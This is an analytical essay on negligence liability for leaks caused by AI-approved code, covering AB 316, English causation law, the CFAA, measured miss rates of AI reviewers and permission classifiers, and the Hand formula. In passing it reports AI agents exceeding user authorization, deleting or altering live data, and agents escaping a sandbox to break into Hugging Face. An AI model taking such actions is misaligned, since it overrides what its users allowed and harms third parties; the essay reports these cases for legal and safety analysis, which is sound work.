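AB 316, the California law that the nonprofit LASST cites against OpenAI, stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy. It applies to the developer, the deployer and the review vendor. The law's text, the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

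So the retailer cannot argue in its defense that the reviewer approved the faulty change autonomously. It can argue that it had tested the reviewer and had no reason to expect it to miss such a fault, or that the vendor had hidden a known weakness. It presumably cannot ask a jury to assign part of the fault to the model, because the model is neither a person nor an entity.

The barred argument will be hard to tell from the permitted ones. A defendant can't argue that "the agent did it by itself" but can argue that "nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do", and the same engineer's testimony could support both. The bill's author called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025), while the law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Baker Botts's description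 is probably more accurate. Blaming a tool was never a strong defense to negligence, so the law may change how defendants phrase their arguments more often than it changes who wins.

### Would a human reviewer have missed the flaw too?

The customer must also prove that the retailer's carelessness caused her loss, usually by showing that the loss would not have happened "but for" the breach. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce considers this test flexible enough for AI, although opaque systems can make it hard to establish what would have happened without the breach.

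The answer depends on which precaution the customer says was missing. If she says a human should have read the change, the retailer will reply that humans miss such flaws too. Her lawyers could test this by giving the same change, mixed in with harmless ones, to twenty competent engineers who don't know about the leak. If fourteen of them spot the missing check, she has decent evidence that a human reviewer would more likely than not have prevented the leak. If only six do, the retailer's lack of human review probably didn't legally cause the leak, even if it was careless.

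She would do better to base her claim on the missing automated test, which would have caught this flaw every time. Causation would then be nearly certain, but to prove breach she would still have to persuade the jury that a reasonable retailer would have had such a test.

The taskforce likes experiments of this kind and, according to A&O Shearman, mentions simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails. OpenAI did something similar when it ran its reviewer on the records of the Hugging Face intrusion. However, a replay can't be more reliable than the records it uses, and a vendor may have replaced the model by the time anyone sues.

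When a defendant's breach of duty has made something hard to prove, English judges treat the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. Mandagere gives the taskforce's examples of a developer that should have ensured certain inputs were recorded, and a professional who should have written down why an output seemed reliable. A judge taking that approach could assume the worst about reviewer verdicts that a retailer should have kept but threw away.

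English courts make a further exception when scientific evidence cannot establish what would have happened. In *Fairchild* (2002), it was enough that the defendants had materially increased the risk of injury. Courts have not applied that approach outside personal injury, so for now it is little help to people whose data has leaked.

### Do criminals and autonomous agents break the chain?

When a thief exploits a flaw, the company that left it there will argue that the thief caused the harm. UPMC argued this, and the Pennsylvania court answered that another person's crime does not excuse a defendant who realized, or should have realized, that criminals were likely to take advantage. This is surely right for data security, because the point of protecting personal data is largely to keep thieves out, and the duty would achieve little if every theft excused the company that made it easy. The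 company's argument is even weaker in the retailer's case, because some of the strangers who saw other people's orders may have only clicked on a link.

Developers have a stronger case when a criminal misuses their product. The taskforce compares them to a knife manufacturer, which is not generally liable when a buyer stabs someone, even though it knows some buyers will. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes two exceptions: a developer or deployer might be liable if the AI was "obviously dangerous", or if it had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it. The more general-purpose the AI, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison with knives, since misuse of a powerful model could do far more damage.

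Neither answer covers an agent that does harm without a criminal's help. When the taskforce consulted on its draft, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers warned that injured people could face a "justice gap", with nobody to sue, if a court treated an AI's unexpected output as a new event that broke the chain of causation. The final statement is fairly reassuring. It compares an autonomous AI to a child, whose actions usually do not break the chain even when they are deliberate. The taskforce concludes that developers or deployers are "highly likely" to be liable for autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. How they supervised the AI, or should have, would be an important part of the assessment. English law thus reaches much the same result as AB 316 without a statute, and under both, defendants can still argue unforeseeability.

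After the intrusions of July 2026, a developer that tests hacking agents could hardly use that exception for an escape from a sandbox.

### Dividing the fault

More than one company can be liable for the same leak, and the companies can sue one another. An expert quoted by the Independent Tribune compared this to a homeowner suing the store that sold a faulty product, and the store then suing the manufacturer.

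In most American states, the jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault. Suppose the customers lose $1 million and a jury finds the retailer 70 percent at fault and the review vendor 30 percent. In some states, the vendor would owe at most $300,000. In others, the customers could collect the full $1 million from either company, which would then have to recover the excess from the other. The difference matters a great deal if one company is a small startup that may be unable to pay its share. The customers can collect from the vendor only if it owed them a duty of care, and the Alabama case suggests that this is far from certain.

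English courts divide damages between defendants under the 1978 Act. They can also apply an approach called material contribution when several wrongdoers caused harm together. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin repeat the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system, that negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push the pollution above a threshold. The injured person may need to prove only that each plant materially contributed to the damage. The retailer's customer would rarely need to rely on this approach, because checks on software usually come one after another. If a working AI reviewer would have stopped the faulty change, and so would a working automated test, then each failure was a "but for" cause.

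In England, an injured person who is partly at fault receives reduced damages, but the reduction never eliminates them. The taskforce's examples of such fault include a user who ignores an AI system's warnings or fails to step in when errors first appear. The retailer's shopper did nothing like this. Hugging Face would have a weaker case if it ever sued for negligence, because OpenAI could point to the weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems that the agents used. OpenAI could also point to the login details that Hugging Face's users had exposed, though the users would be more at fault for those than Hugging Face.

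### Why the hacking statute does not replace negligence

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows private lawsuits without proof of a duty of care. But the defendant must have intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or exceeded authorized access, and obtained information from the computer. The claimant must also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

Amazon tried to use the act against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. The assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions. Amazon had told Perplexity to stay out of its store, and a district court ordered it to comply while the case continued. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that order. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic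 AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how the act applies to AI agents.

The decision depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, and Smith concluded that the user gained access, using the assistant as a tool. He added that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability, and that courts should resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute against liability. Perplexity had also argued that any intent belonged to the user, but the court did not need to decide how intent works when software acts. Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court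 Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling would not help OpenAI much. No outside user sent its agents into Hugging Face, so if the agents were a tool, the natural conclusion is that OpenAI was using it. Smith expressly left open whether a company might control an agent closely enough to gain access through it. Intent would be harder for a claimant to establish, because OpenAI meant to run a hacking test inside a sandbox, not to enter anyone else's servers. The claimant would have to argue that the agents' purpose counts as OpenAI's, or that OpenAI carried on after it knew what they were doing.

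The act does not help the retailer's customer. The retailer left its own system unsecured rather than breaking into someone else's, and the act expressly rules out claims for the negligent design of software.

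## How reliable are AI reviewers, and how would a court weigh their errors?

A customer who establishes a duty of care must still prove breach, and much of the evidence would concern how often AI reviewers fail. The usual measure is the miss rate, the share of dangerous items that a reviewer lets through. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, it ranged from about 1 percent to nearly 100 percent, depending mostly on what the reviewer had to check and how much it knew about the task. A reviewer also has a false-block rate, the share of harmless items it stops. A reviewer that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero, so neither rate means much without the other.

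### Checking an agent's actions

Anthropic tested the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode on three sets of actions. The classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary commands from employees' sessions. It missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it shouldn't go, and 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic calls the 17 percent "the honest number", and it is the most useful of the three because the cases came from real work. But it is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent.

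In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to tidy up a code change, the classifier counted that request as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code.

Anthropic could have had fewer misses if it had accepted more interruptions. The classifier's quick first stage, which is instructed to block when in doubt, missed only 6.6 percent of the real cases but blocked 8.5 percent of harmless commands. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first stage flagged and releases most of it. This cuts wrongful blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless commands, but raises misses from 6.6 to 17 percent. That is probably a good tradeoff for everyday coding. A claimant's lawyer could still ask why a company accepted it for commands that touch customer data.

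AI reviewers did much worse on a harder test run by outside researchers. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 maintenance tasks with deliberately vague instructions. For example, a user might ask the agent to remove old files from a range of tickets without saying that it should delete only the user's own files. The agents proposed 143 actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 (54 percent), Qwen Code's 28 of 35 (80 percent) and Codex's 78 of 84 (93 percent). The reviewers blocked forbidden and permitted actions at such similar rates that the researchers could not show that the reviewers were distinguishing between the two.

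These figures are less damning than they look, because 132 of the 143 actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. A human approver with the same information would also have had to guess. When the researchers added a short statement of the limits and resubmitted the same actions, the miss rate fell to 8 percent for Claude Code, 20 percent for Qwen Code and between 20 and 26 percent for Codex, and all three reviewers blocked fewer permitted actions. The agents also improved, proposing no forbidden actions in 384 new runs with the limits stated.

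Switching the reviewer to a stronger model from the same company helped less than improving its instructions. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more after the switch. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict and the product treats a refusal as a block.

The deployer is responsible for stating the limits, and doing so takes very little effort, so a company that gave its agent a vague instruction and then blamed the reviewer for approving the result would have a weak defense. The improvement may be smaller in practice, because Yang and colleagues took their statements of the limits from the test's answer key, whereas a real company has to work out its own rules and may forget some. Clear rules also didn't prevent every error. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorized and of medium risk but approved 16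 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. A deployer would find it hard to explain in court a log showing that its reviewer approved actions it had rated as poorly authorized.

### Human approval

Asking a person instead of an AI reviewer can lead to severe approval fatigue, the inattention that constant prompts cause. According to Anthropic's latest count, Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

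In another experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company, gave them a coding project, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent). Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

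Anthropic sells the product that performed best in this comparison, and the testers had less at stake than engineers working on their own company's systems, but the gap is too wide for either fact to explain. A defense that "a person approved every command" is weak unless the company can also show that the person was paying attention.

People were not a good backstop for the classifier either. Testers stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, or about 5 percent, even though these were the commands that most needed a second check. They would have stopped 137 of the 937 that it caught, or about 15 percent.

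The alternative to an AI reviewer is often no check at all, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Anthropic found that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting live data, appeared in 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the two groups of users may explain part of the gap.

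### Checking code

Reviewing code is a different task from clicking "approve", and AI reviewers have improved at it very quickly. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) tested a preview version of GitHub's reviewer from early 2025 on seven collections of deliberately vulnerable code, containing hundreds of documented flaws. The reviewer made fewer than 20 comments in total, mostly about spelling and style. It read 1,011 files of a website built to teach security and reported a single typing error. Because the product was an early preview, these results don't show how well current reviewers perform.

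Airbnb has since tested AI reviewers on security flaws from its own code (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, 2026). It traced 40 flaws that outside researchers, hired testers and its own engineers had confirmed to the code changes that introduced them. It then gave those changes to three models, with the same instructions that its live reviewer uses. GPT-5.5 found 52.5 percent of the flaws, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 32.5 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 found 17.5 percent. The sample is small, so GPT-5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38 to 67 percent.

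Newer models have replaced all three, but the reasons for the misses are still instructive. In 12 of the 40 cases, Opus 4.7 reported no problems and opened no files, typically because the change was small and looked harmless. Sonnet 4.6 sometimes found a permission check on neighboring code and treated it as covering the code under review. A reviewer could easily miss the retailer's faulty orders page the same way. The setup also affected the results, since Airbnb's instructions told the reviewer to prefer missing a theoretical problem to raising a false alarm. When the researchers instead asked the models to search the existing code for flaws, Sonnet 4.6 found 71 percent of the flaws in a similar set.

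The largest of these tests, reported in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), used newer models. Its benchmark, SecPRBench, contains 265 real changes that introduced security flaws into nine major open-source projects, including the Firefox browser and the encryption library OpenSSL. Eight models reviewed each change with access to the surrounding code but no hint of what was wrong, and they got credit only if they explained the actual flaw. Grok 4.6 found the most flaws, 78.1 percent, and MiniMax M3 the fewest, 32.5 percent. The scores of GPT-6 sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 did not differ significantly from Grok's.

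The models found 73 percent of memory errors on average but only about half of logic errors. The retailer's missing ownership check is a logic error, but it was in a website, and the benchmark covers systems software. A specialized security tool does not always find more flaws. OpenAI's security plugin found a share of flaws 8.3 percentage points lower than the same model did without it, while Anthropic's security setup found a share 7.7 points higher, at roughly ten times the cost.

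A reviewer can also block a bad change for the wrong reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the commercial reviewer CodeRabbit on 12 changes to real projects, each with a serious flaw. CodeRabbit blocked ten of them but correctly identified and supported the real flaw in only four. One of the 12 changes failed to check that a record belonged to the user's own project, much as the retailer's page failed to check who owned an order. A reviewer blocked that change over an unrelated problem with the display of secrets. A developer who fixed only the reported problem would have left the serious one in place, so a vendor that advertises its block rate may be overstating how well its product protects users.

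### Flaws that people had missed

All 265 changes in SecPRBench had passed whatever checks their projects used, and those projects include some of the most closely watched software in the world. Grok 4.6 found 207 of the flaws in those changes. Chen and colleagues ran their own AI reviewer, PRGuard, on past changes to production software. They confirmed 12 previously undisclosed vulnerabilities in five widely used projects, with a working demonstration of each vulnerability.

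This is good evidence that an AI reviewer adds something to human review. It doesn't show that AI reviewers are better than people, because a collection of flaws that people missed contains none of the flaws they caught. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents supersede human inspection. To support that, someone would have to test AI reviewers on flaws that careful human reviewers catch and count the misses. The paper also concedes that a human reviewer who is unsure will usually say so, whereas a model may simply approve, a difference that matters for safety.

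### Why a second AI reviewer adds less than it seems to

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 percent of dangerous changes. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 percent will get past both. But AI reviewers have correlated errors, meaning they tend to make mistakes on the same items.

SecPRBench gives the most direct evidence for code. All eight models missed the same 23 flaws. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. GPT-5.6 sol found 56 percent of all the flaws, but only four of the 63 that the newer GPT-6 sol had missed. Combining models from different companies worked better. GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3 together found 31 of the 58 flaws that Grok missed. All three still missed the other 27, compared with the three or four expected if their errors had been independent.

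Other researchers have found the same pattern outside code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Errors were more correlated between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies. A deployer that buys the two best reviewers from rival firms may therefore get less variety than it expects.

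Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, puts a number on the loss. He had nine models from seven companies judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and used a standard formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly.

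Majority votes somewhat overstate the problem for a deployer, which can block a change if any reviewer objects. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the Colombian questions. But if any reviewer can block a change, their false alarms also add up.

Models may also favor their own output. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models and found that the graders overrated weaker ones. In several cases, they especially overrated models from their own company. A grader marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. *The End of Code Review* accepts that this could happen when one family of models both writes and reviews code. The retailer bought its reviewer from an outside vendor, but the vendor may have built it on the same model as the coding agent, which the retailer could have found out by asking.

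### The Hand formula

None of these miss rates is high or low enough to decide a negligence case by itself. A court has to compare the remaining danger with the cost of reducing it, a comparison American lawyers usually explain with United States v. Carroll Towing Co., a case about a barge.

In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor after a tug's crew had adjusted the mooring lines, and sank with a cargo of flour. The attendant whom the barge's owner employed had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner was partly to blame for leaving the barge unattended. He wrote that the answer depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the seriousness of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner was careless if

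$$B < P \times L$$

The expected harm is the probability of a loss (P) times its size (L). If a $500,000 loss has a 1 percent chance of happening, the expected harm is $5,000, and reasonable care requires a precaution that would remove the danger for less than that. Hand put no figures into his formula. He observed that the harbor was crowded and busy in wartime, and concluded that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

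Section 3 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts makes the same comparison but does not require multiplication. It calls its three factors "primary", which leaves room for others. English judges weigh similar considerations without a formula. In *Latimer v AEC* (1953), a flood had left a factory floor slippery, and an injured worker argued that the company should have closed the factory. The House of Lords thought closing it would have been too drastic a response to the risk.

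In practice, the claimant names a precaution the defendant didn't take, and the court compares its cost with the extra harm it would have prevented, given the precautions already in place. The retailer therefore can't win just by showing that its AI reviewer prevented millions of dollars in losses, because the customer isn't complaining that the retailer used one. Showing that the retailer could have spent more isn't enough for the customer to win either.

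### What the next precaution would cost the retailer

The following figures are invented. The retailer's agent makes 10,000 changes a year, ten of them dangerous, and each dangerous change that goes live causes $500,000 of harm. Without review, the expected harm is $5 million a year.

An AI reviewer costs $50,000 a year and misses 20 percent of the dangerous changes, so it prevents $4 million of harm and leaves $1 million unprevented. Human review costs $100 a change and catches half of the dangerous changes the AI reviewer missed. The retailer knows that 500 of the changes touch customer data, and those 500 contain nine of the ten dangerous ones. The table compares the options, assuming a second AI reviewer would cost as much as the first.

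| Precaution | Yearly cost | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| First AI reviewer, all changes | $50,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Then human review of the 500 changes touching customer data | $50,000 | $450,000 |
| Then human review of the other 9,500 | $950,000 | $50,000 |
| Or a second AI reviewer with independent errors | $50,000 | $800,000 |
| Or a second AI reviewer that misses 80% of what the first missed | $50,000 | $200,000 |

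On these figures, the retailer was careless not to have people review the 500 changes, because the review would prevent losses of nine times its cost. It was not careless to leave the other 9,500 to the AI reviewer.

Much depends on how the lawyers describe the missing precaution. Human review of all 10,000 changes would cost $1 million and prevent $500,000 of harm, so the retailer would want the jury to consider only two options, reviewing all of them or none. The customer's lawyer should ask only about reviewing the 500. The argument against human review of every change will also get stronger as agents write more code. Chen and colleagues cite GitHub's report that monthly code changes saved there rose from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion between April and August 2026.

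Correlated errors cut the value of the second AI reviewer from $800,000 to $200,000, but it is still worth its price. If its errors overlapped with the first reviewer's as heavily as GPT-5.6 sol's did with GPT-6 sol's, it would prevent only about $63,000 of harm and would barely be worth buying. Adding it would not excuse the retailer from human review of the 500 changes, because that review would prevent $90,000 of harm for $50,000 even if the second AI reviewer's errors were fully independent.

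### How realistic are the figures?

A 20 percent miss rate is close to the best results in SecPRBench and much lower than any Airbnb measured on new changes. If the retailer's reviewer missed 47.5 percent, as GPT-5.5 did at Airbnb, about $2.4 million of expected harm would remain, and human review of the 500 changes would prevent more than $1 million of it. Skipping human review therefore looks less reasonable when the AI reviewer is poor.

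The $50,000 price is plausible for the computing. In SecPRBench, a review cost an estimated $0.44 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $3.20 with Grok 4.6, which would come to $4,400 and $32,000 for 10,000 changes. But an engineer would also have to read the comments. Grok made about three per change, and nearly as many on versions of the code where the flaw had been fixed. At two minutes each, 30,000 comments would take 1,000 hours to read, which the retailer could fairly count as part of the burden.

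The weakest assumption is that people catch half of what the AI reviewer missed. Human review of the 500 changes pays for itself only if people catch at least 5.6 percent of what it missed. In Anthropic's experiment, people stopped 5.2 percent of the dangerous commands that the classifier had missed. Reviewers as inattentive as those testers would prevent about $47,000 of harm at a cost of $50,000, and the retailer would win on this issue. An engineer who reads ten changes a week should do far better than a tester facing a fiftieth prompt, but the customer would need evidence of that. The calculation also gives companies a reason not to add an "approve" button and call it human review.

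The missing automated test is again the customer's better argument. Suppose one of the ten dangerous changes each year is a missing ownership check. The AI reviewer lets a fifth of those through, so the expected harm is $100,000 a year. A test that always catches the mistake is worth having if it costs less than that, and an engineer could probably write one in a few days.

### How known failures affect foreseeability

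The probability in Hand's formula is the one a reasonable company would have estimated beforehand. In early 2025, a deployer had little public evidence about AI code reviewers. By late 2026, it had vendors' own error rates, several independent tests, and news of agents that had deleted a database and broken into other companies. This evidence makes it even harder to argue that a miss was unforeseeable.

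A court may not expect every retailer to read research papers, but it is likely to expect a company to read the documentation of a product it relies on. A company's own records of its agents' behavior are even more damaging, because they show that it knew what the agents were liable to do. Anthropic, for example, keeps an internal log of incidents in which agents overstepped, including attempts to alter a live database. Keeping such a log is still good practice, and a reviewer's record of blocked actions is also evidence that the reviewer works.

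A company would be mistaken to avoid measuring its reviewer's miss rate for this reason, because a court deciding negligence would also consider what the company could reasonably have found out. Airbnb's method needs only records of past flaws and the changes that fixed them, which many security teams already keep. A retailer that had tested its reviewer on 40 of its own past flaws would know whether the reviewer tended to overlook missing ownership checks, and could use the result to decide which changes people should read.

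Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an AI's unexpected behavior as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. That would be fair if the company knew of the general danger and did nothing about it, but unfair if jurors inferred carelessness from the leak alone. A reviewer that misses one dangerous change in five will sometimes miss one even when the company has taken every sensible precaution.

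### Objections to the sums

Nobody knows the exact probabilities the formula requires. The retailer cannot say that exactly ten of its changes are dangerous, and a leak might cost $20,000 or $20 million. But a court can ask how wrong the figures would have to be to change the answer. With the other assumptions unchanged, human review of the 500 changes is worthwhile if a dangerous change causes more than about $56,000 of harm, while review of the other 9,500 is worthwhile only above $9.5 million. If the harm falls between those figures, a court can conclude that only the 500 changes warrant human review, without knowing the true cost of a leak. When the answer depends on a guess, as it does for the attentiveness of human reviewers, the formula is mainly useful for identifying what the lawyers need to argue about.

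Hand himself wrote in *Conway v. O'Brien* (1940), seven years before the barge case, that these factors are practically impossible to estimate in numbers. He added that the law leaves the choice to a jury because the jury's decision is most likely to match common standards.

Juries don't usually do this calculation. Judges typically tell them to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, and many jurors never hear of the formula. They may give more weight to what other retailers do, or to how the company's engineers come across as witnesses. Some experiments suggest that mock jurors can get angrier at a company when it shows that it weighed safety against cost. The calculation is likely to matter more to expert witnesses, lawyers negotiating a settlement, and judges deciding whether a case is strong enough to go to a jury.

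A company doing this arithmetic may also count only its own losses. The formula includes harm to other people, so the retailer must count what a leak does to its customers as well as its own legal bills and lost sales. Some of that harm is hard to price. The orders page shows home addresses, for example, so a customer's violent former partner could use a leak to find them. Some legal philosophers object to the comparison itself, because it lets a company impose a risk on people whenever protecting them would cost more than their expected loss.

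A company can take every precaution that passes the test and still leave substantial risk. If the retailer adds both human review of the 500 changes and the second AI reviewer with correlated errors, the expected harm falls to about $440,000 a year, or a little under one dangerous change. If no further precaution was worth its cost, the retailer was not negligent, and the customers would have to bear that $440,000 themselves. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework when reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to other people.

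## Does following industry practice settle the question?

Industry custom, meaning what others in the same business usually do, is evidence of reasonable care but seldom decides a case. Both sides will also tell jurors what other companies do, because few jurors will multiply probabilities by losses. If many online retailers let an AI reviewer approve code, the retailer will argue that it did the same.

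### The tugs without radios

The leading American case is *The T. J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932), another of Judge Learned Hand's barge disputes, decided 15 years before the *Anna C* case. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, towards New York when a gale sank the last barge in each tow. Hand considered whether the tugs should have carried radio receivers, which would have warned them of the weather. The crews had brought their own radios, but these didn't work. Four other tows took shelter that afternoon, partly because of the morning forecast, and the evening forecast was worse.

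The court held the tugs' owner liable even though only one towing company equipped its tugs with radios. Whitney's *Case brief* reprints Hand's reasoning that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must in the end say what is required. A suitable receiver was cheap, reasonably reliable if maintained, and a great protection to the barges.

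In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand found "no custom at all" about radios on tugs, since some tugs had them and some did not. Lawyers cite the case for his statement that an entire industry can be careless, but he didn't need that point to decide it. Companies' use of AI reviewers is just as uneven, so the case is a closer match for them than its reputation suggests.

Section 13 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts takes the same approach. Under the section, as quoted in H2O's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*, complying with custom is evidence that a defendant was not negligent, but a jury may still find negligence. Departing from custom in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence, but it is also not conclusive. *Industry Custom* (2017), a guide to Missouri evidence law, adds that a court there may disregard a custom even when nobody has challenged the evidence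 for it.

Juries still give weight to custom, with good reason. Custom reflects the experience of many people, and it shows that a precaution is practical and that the defendant could have learned of it from others. A retailer that had never heard that AI reviewers can overlook missing ownership checks would have a stronger defense if no other retailer had heard of it either.

### Would software engineers get the deference that doctors get?

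Courts have traditionally deferred more to the customs of doctors than to those of tug owners. In American medical cases, professional custom has usually set the standard of care, so a doctor who does what competent doctors do is not negligent, even if a jury would have preferred something safer.

The English rule comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy because the hospital had given him no muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about whether to use relaxants. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper, and the hospital won. According to Clyde & Co, the *Bolam* test still applies when clinicians use AI.

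In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a two-year-old boy suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to attend him. The House of Lords limited the test by ruling that a judge may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis, even if eminent doctors hold it. The Lords expected this to be rare, and the boy's family lost.

*Helling v. Carey* (1974) is the famous American exception. Barbara Helling lost much of her sight to glaucoma, which her ophthalmologists had not tested for because she was in her early thirties and the profession didn't routinely test people under 40. At her age the disease affected about one person in 25,000. The Washington Supreme Court quoted Hand's remarks about lagging industries and held the doctors negligent anyway, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless. The state's legislature responded with a statute the next year, and few courts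 elsewhere have followed the decision. But the law has moved closer to treating doctors like other defendants. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* notes that the American Law Institute's 2024 Restatement on medical malpractice defines the standard as what a reasonable physician would do, which customary practice informs but does not determine.

American software engineers probably won't get even the reduced deference. Courts have mostly refused to recognize "computer malpractice", as a federal court in New Jersey did in *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979). Programmers generally need no license, and no professional body can stop them from practicing. The courts' refusal usually helps software companies by sparing them a professional's higher standard of care, but here it would keep them from asking a court to let their own profession define what is careful.

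An English court would be more open to the argument, because *Bolam* covers anyone who claims a special skill. A vendor that undertook to review code for security flaws might well qualify. The retailer is a weaker candidate because it sells goods, not engineering services. If a court applied *Bolam* to the retailer, the retailer would need experts to testify that a responsible body of engineers would merge a change to a page of customer data on an AI reviewer's approval alone.

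### What companies do now

AI code review is common, but estimates of how common depend on the survey question. In LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026), 28 percent of respondents said they used AI tools for code review, up from 17 percent in 2025. But 68 percent said AI had influenced how they review code, and 86 percent of those used it to find problems before a person looked. That is 58 percent of all respondents, about twice the first figure, so each side's expert could cite whichever number helps their case.

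GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot now accounts for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, and that over 12,000 organizations run it on every change. GitHub describes it as a reliable first pass, so these figures don't show that anyone lets it approve code alone.

Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* reports a March 2026 survey of 500 American engineers and engineering leaders, 79 percent of whom said their organizations had automated gates that block AI-written code if it breaks company policy. These gates may be ordinary tests rather than AI reviewers. Qodo, which sells AI review, attributes the largest companies' frequent outages partly to a lack of gates, but its figures support this only weakly. Companies with 2,501 to 5,000 employees were more likely than average to have gates, at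 84 percent, but 27 percent of them had suffered an outage caused by AI-written code, slightly above the 25 percent average.

Good figures on approval by AI alone are harder to find. Atlassian's *The Agentic Pivot* found that 36 percent of engineering leaders had teams running agents with limited human intervention, but that covers much more than approving code. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 agent-written changes that projects on GitHub merged in May and June 2026, and found no human reviewer for 44.3 percent of them. The retailer's lawyer might cite that figure, but it doesn't show that an AI reviewer checked those changes, or that the person who merged them hadn't read them first.

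A few companies have described in detail their rules for merging code without human review. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes the web-hosting company's system, in which a model labels each change as high or low risk. Low-risk changes, such as styling and documentation, are approved automatically, while changes to logins, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure always need human review. Fixed rules override the model for changes to more than about a hundred files and for changes to protected folders.

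Vercel merged 671 low-risk changes this way and later reversed none of them. It had reversed two of 513 comparable changes that people did review. That is a good result for a company worried about broken pages, but it is less informative about leaks, which may go unnoticed and so never prompt a reversal. The model marked 92 percent of security changes as high risk, so about one in twelve could have skipped human review unless a fixed rule caught it. The model also labels a change low risk when it finds no evidence of danger in the code, and a change that leaves out a check may contain little such evidence. The retailer's orders page, for example, could have passed as a change to the site's appearance.

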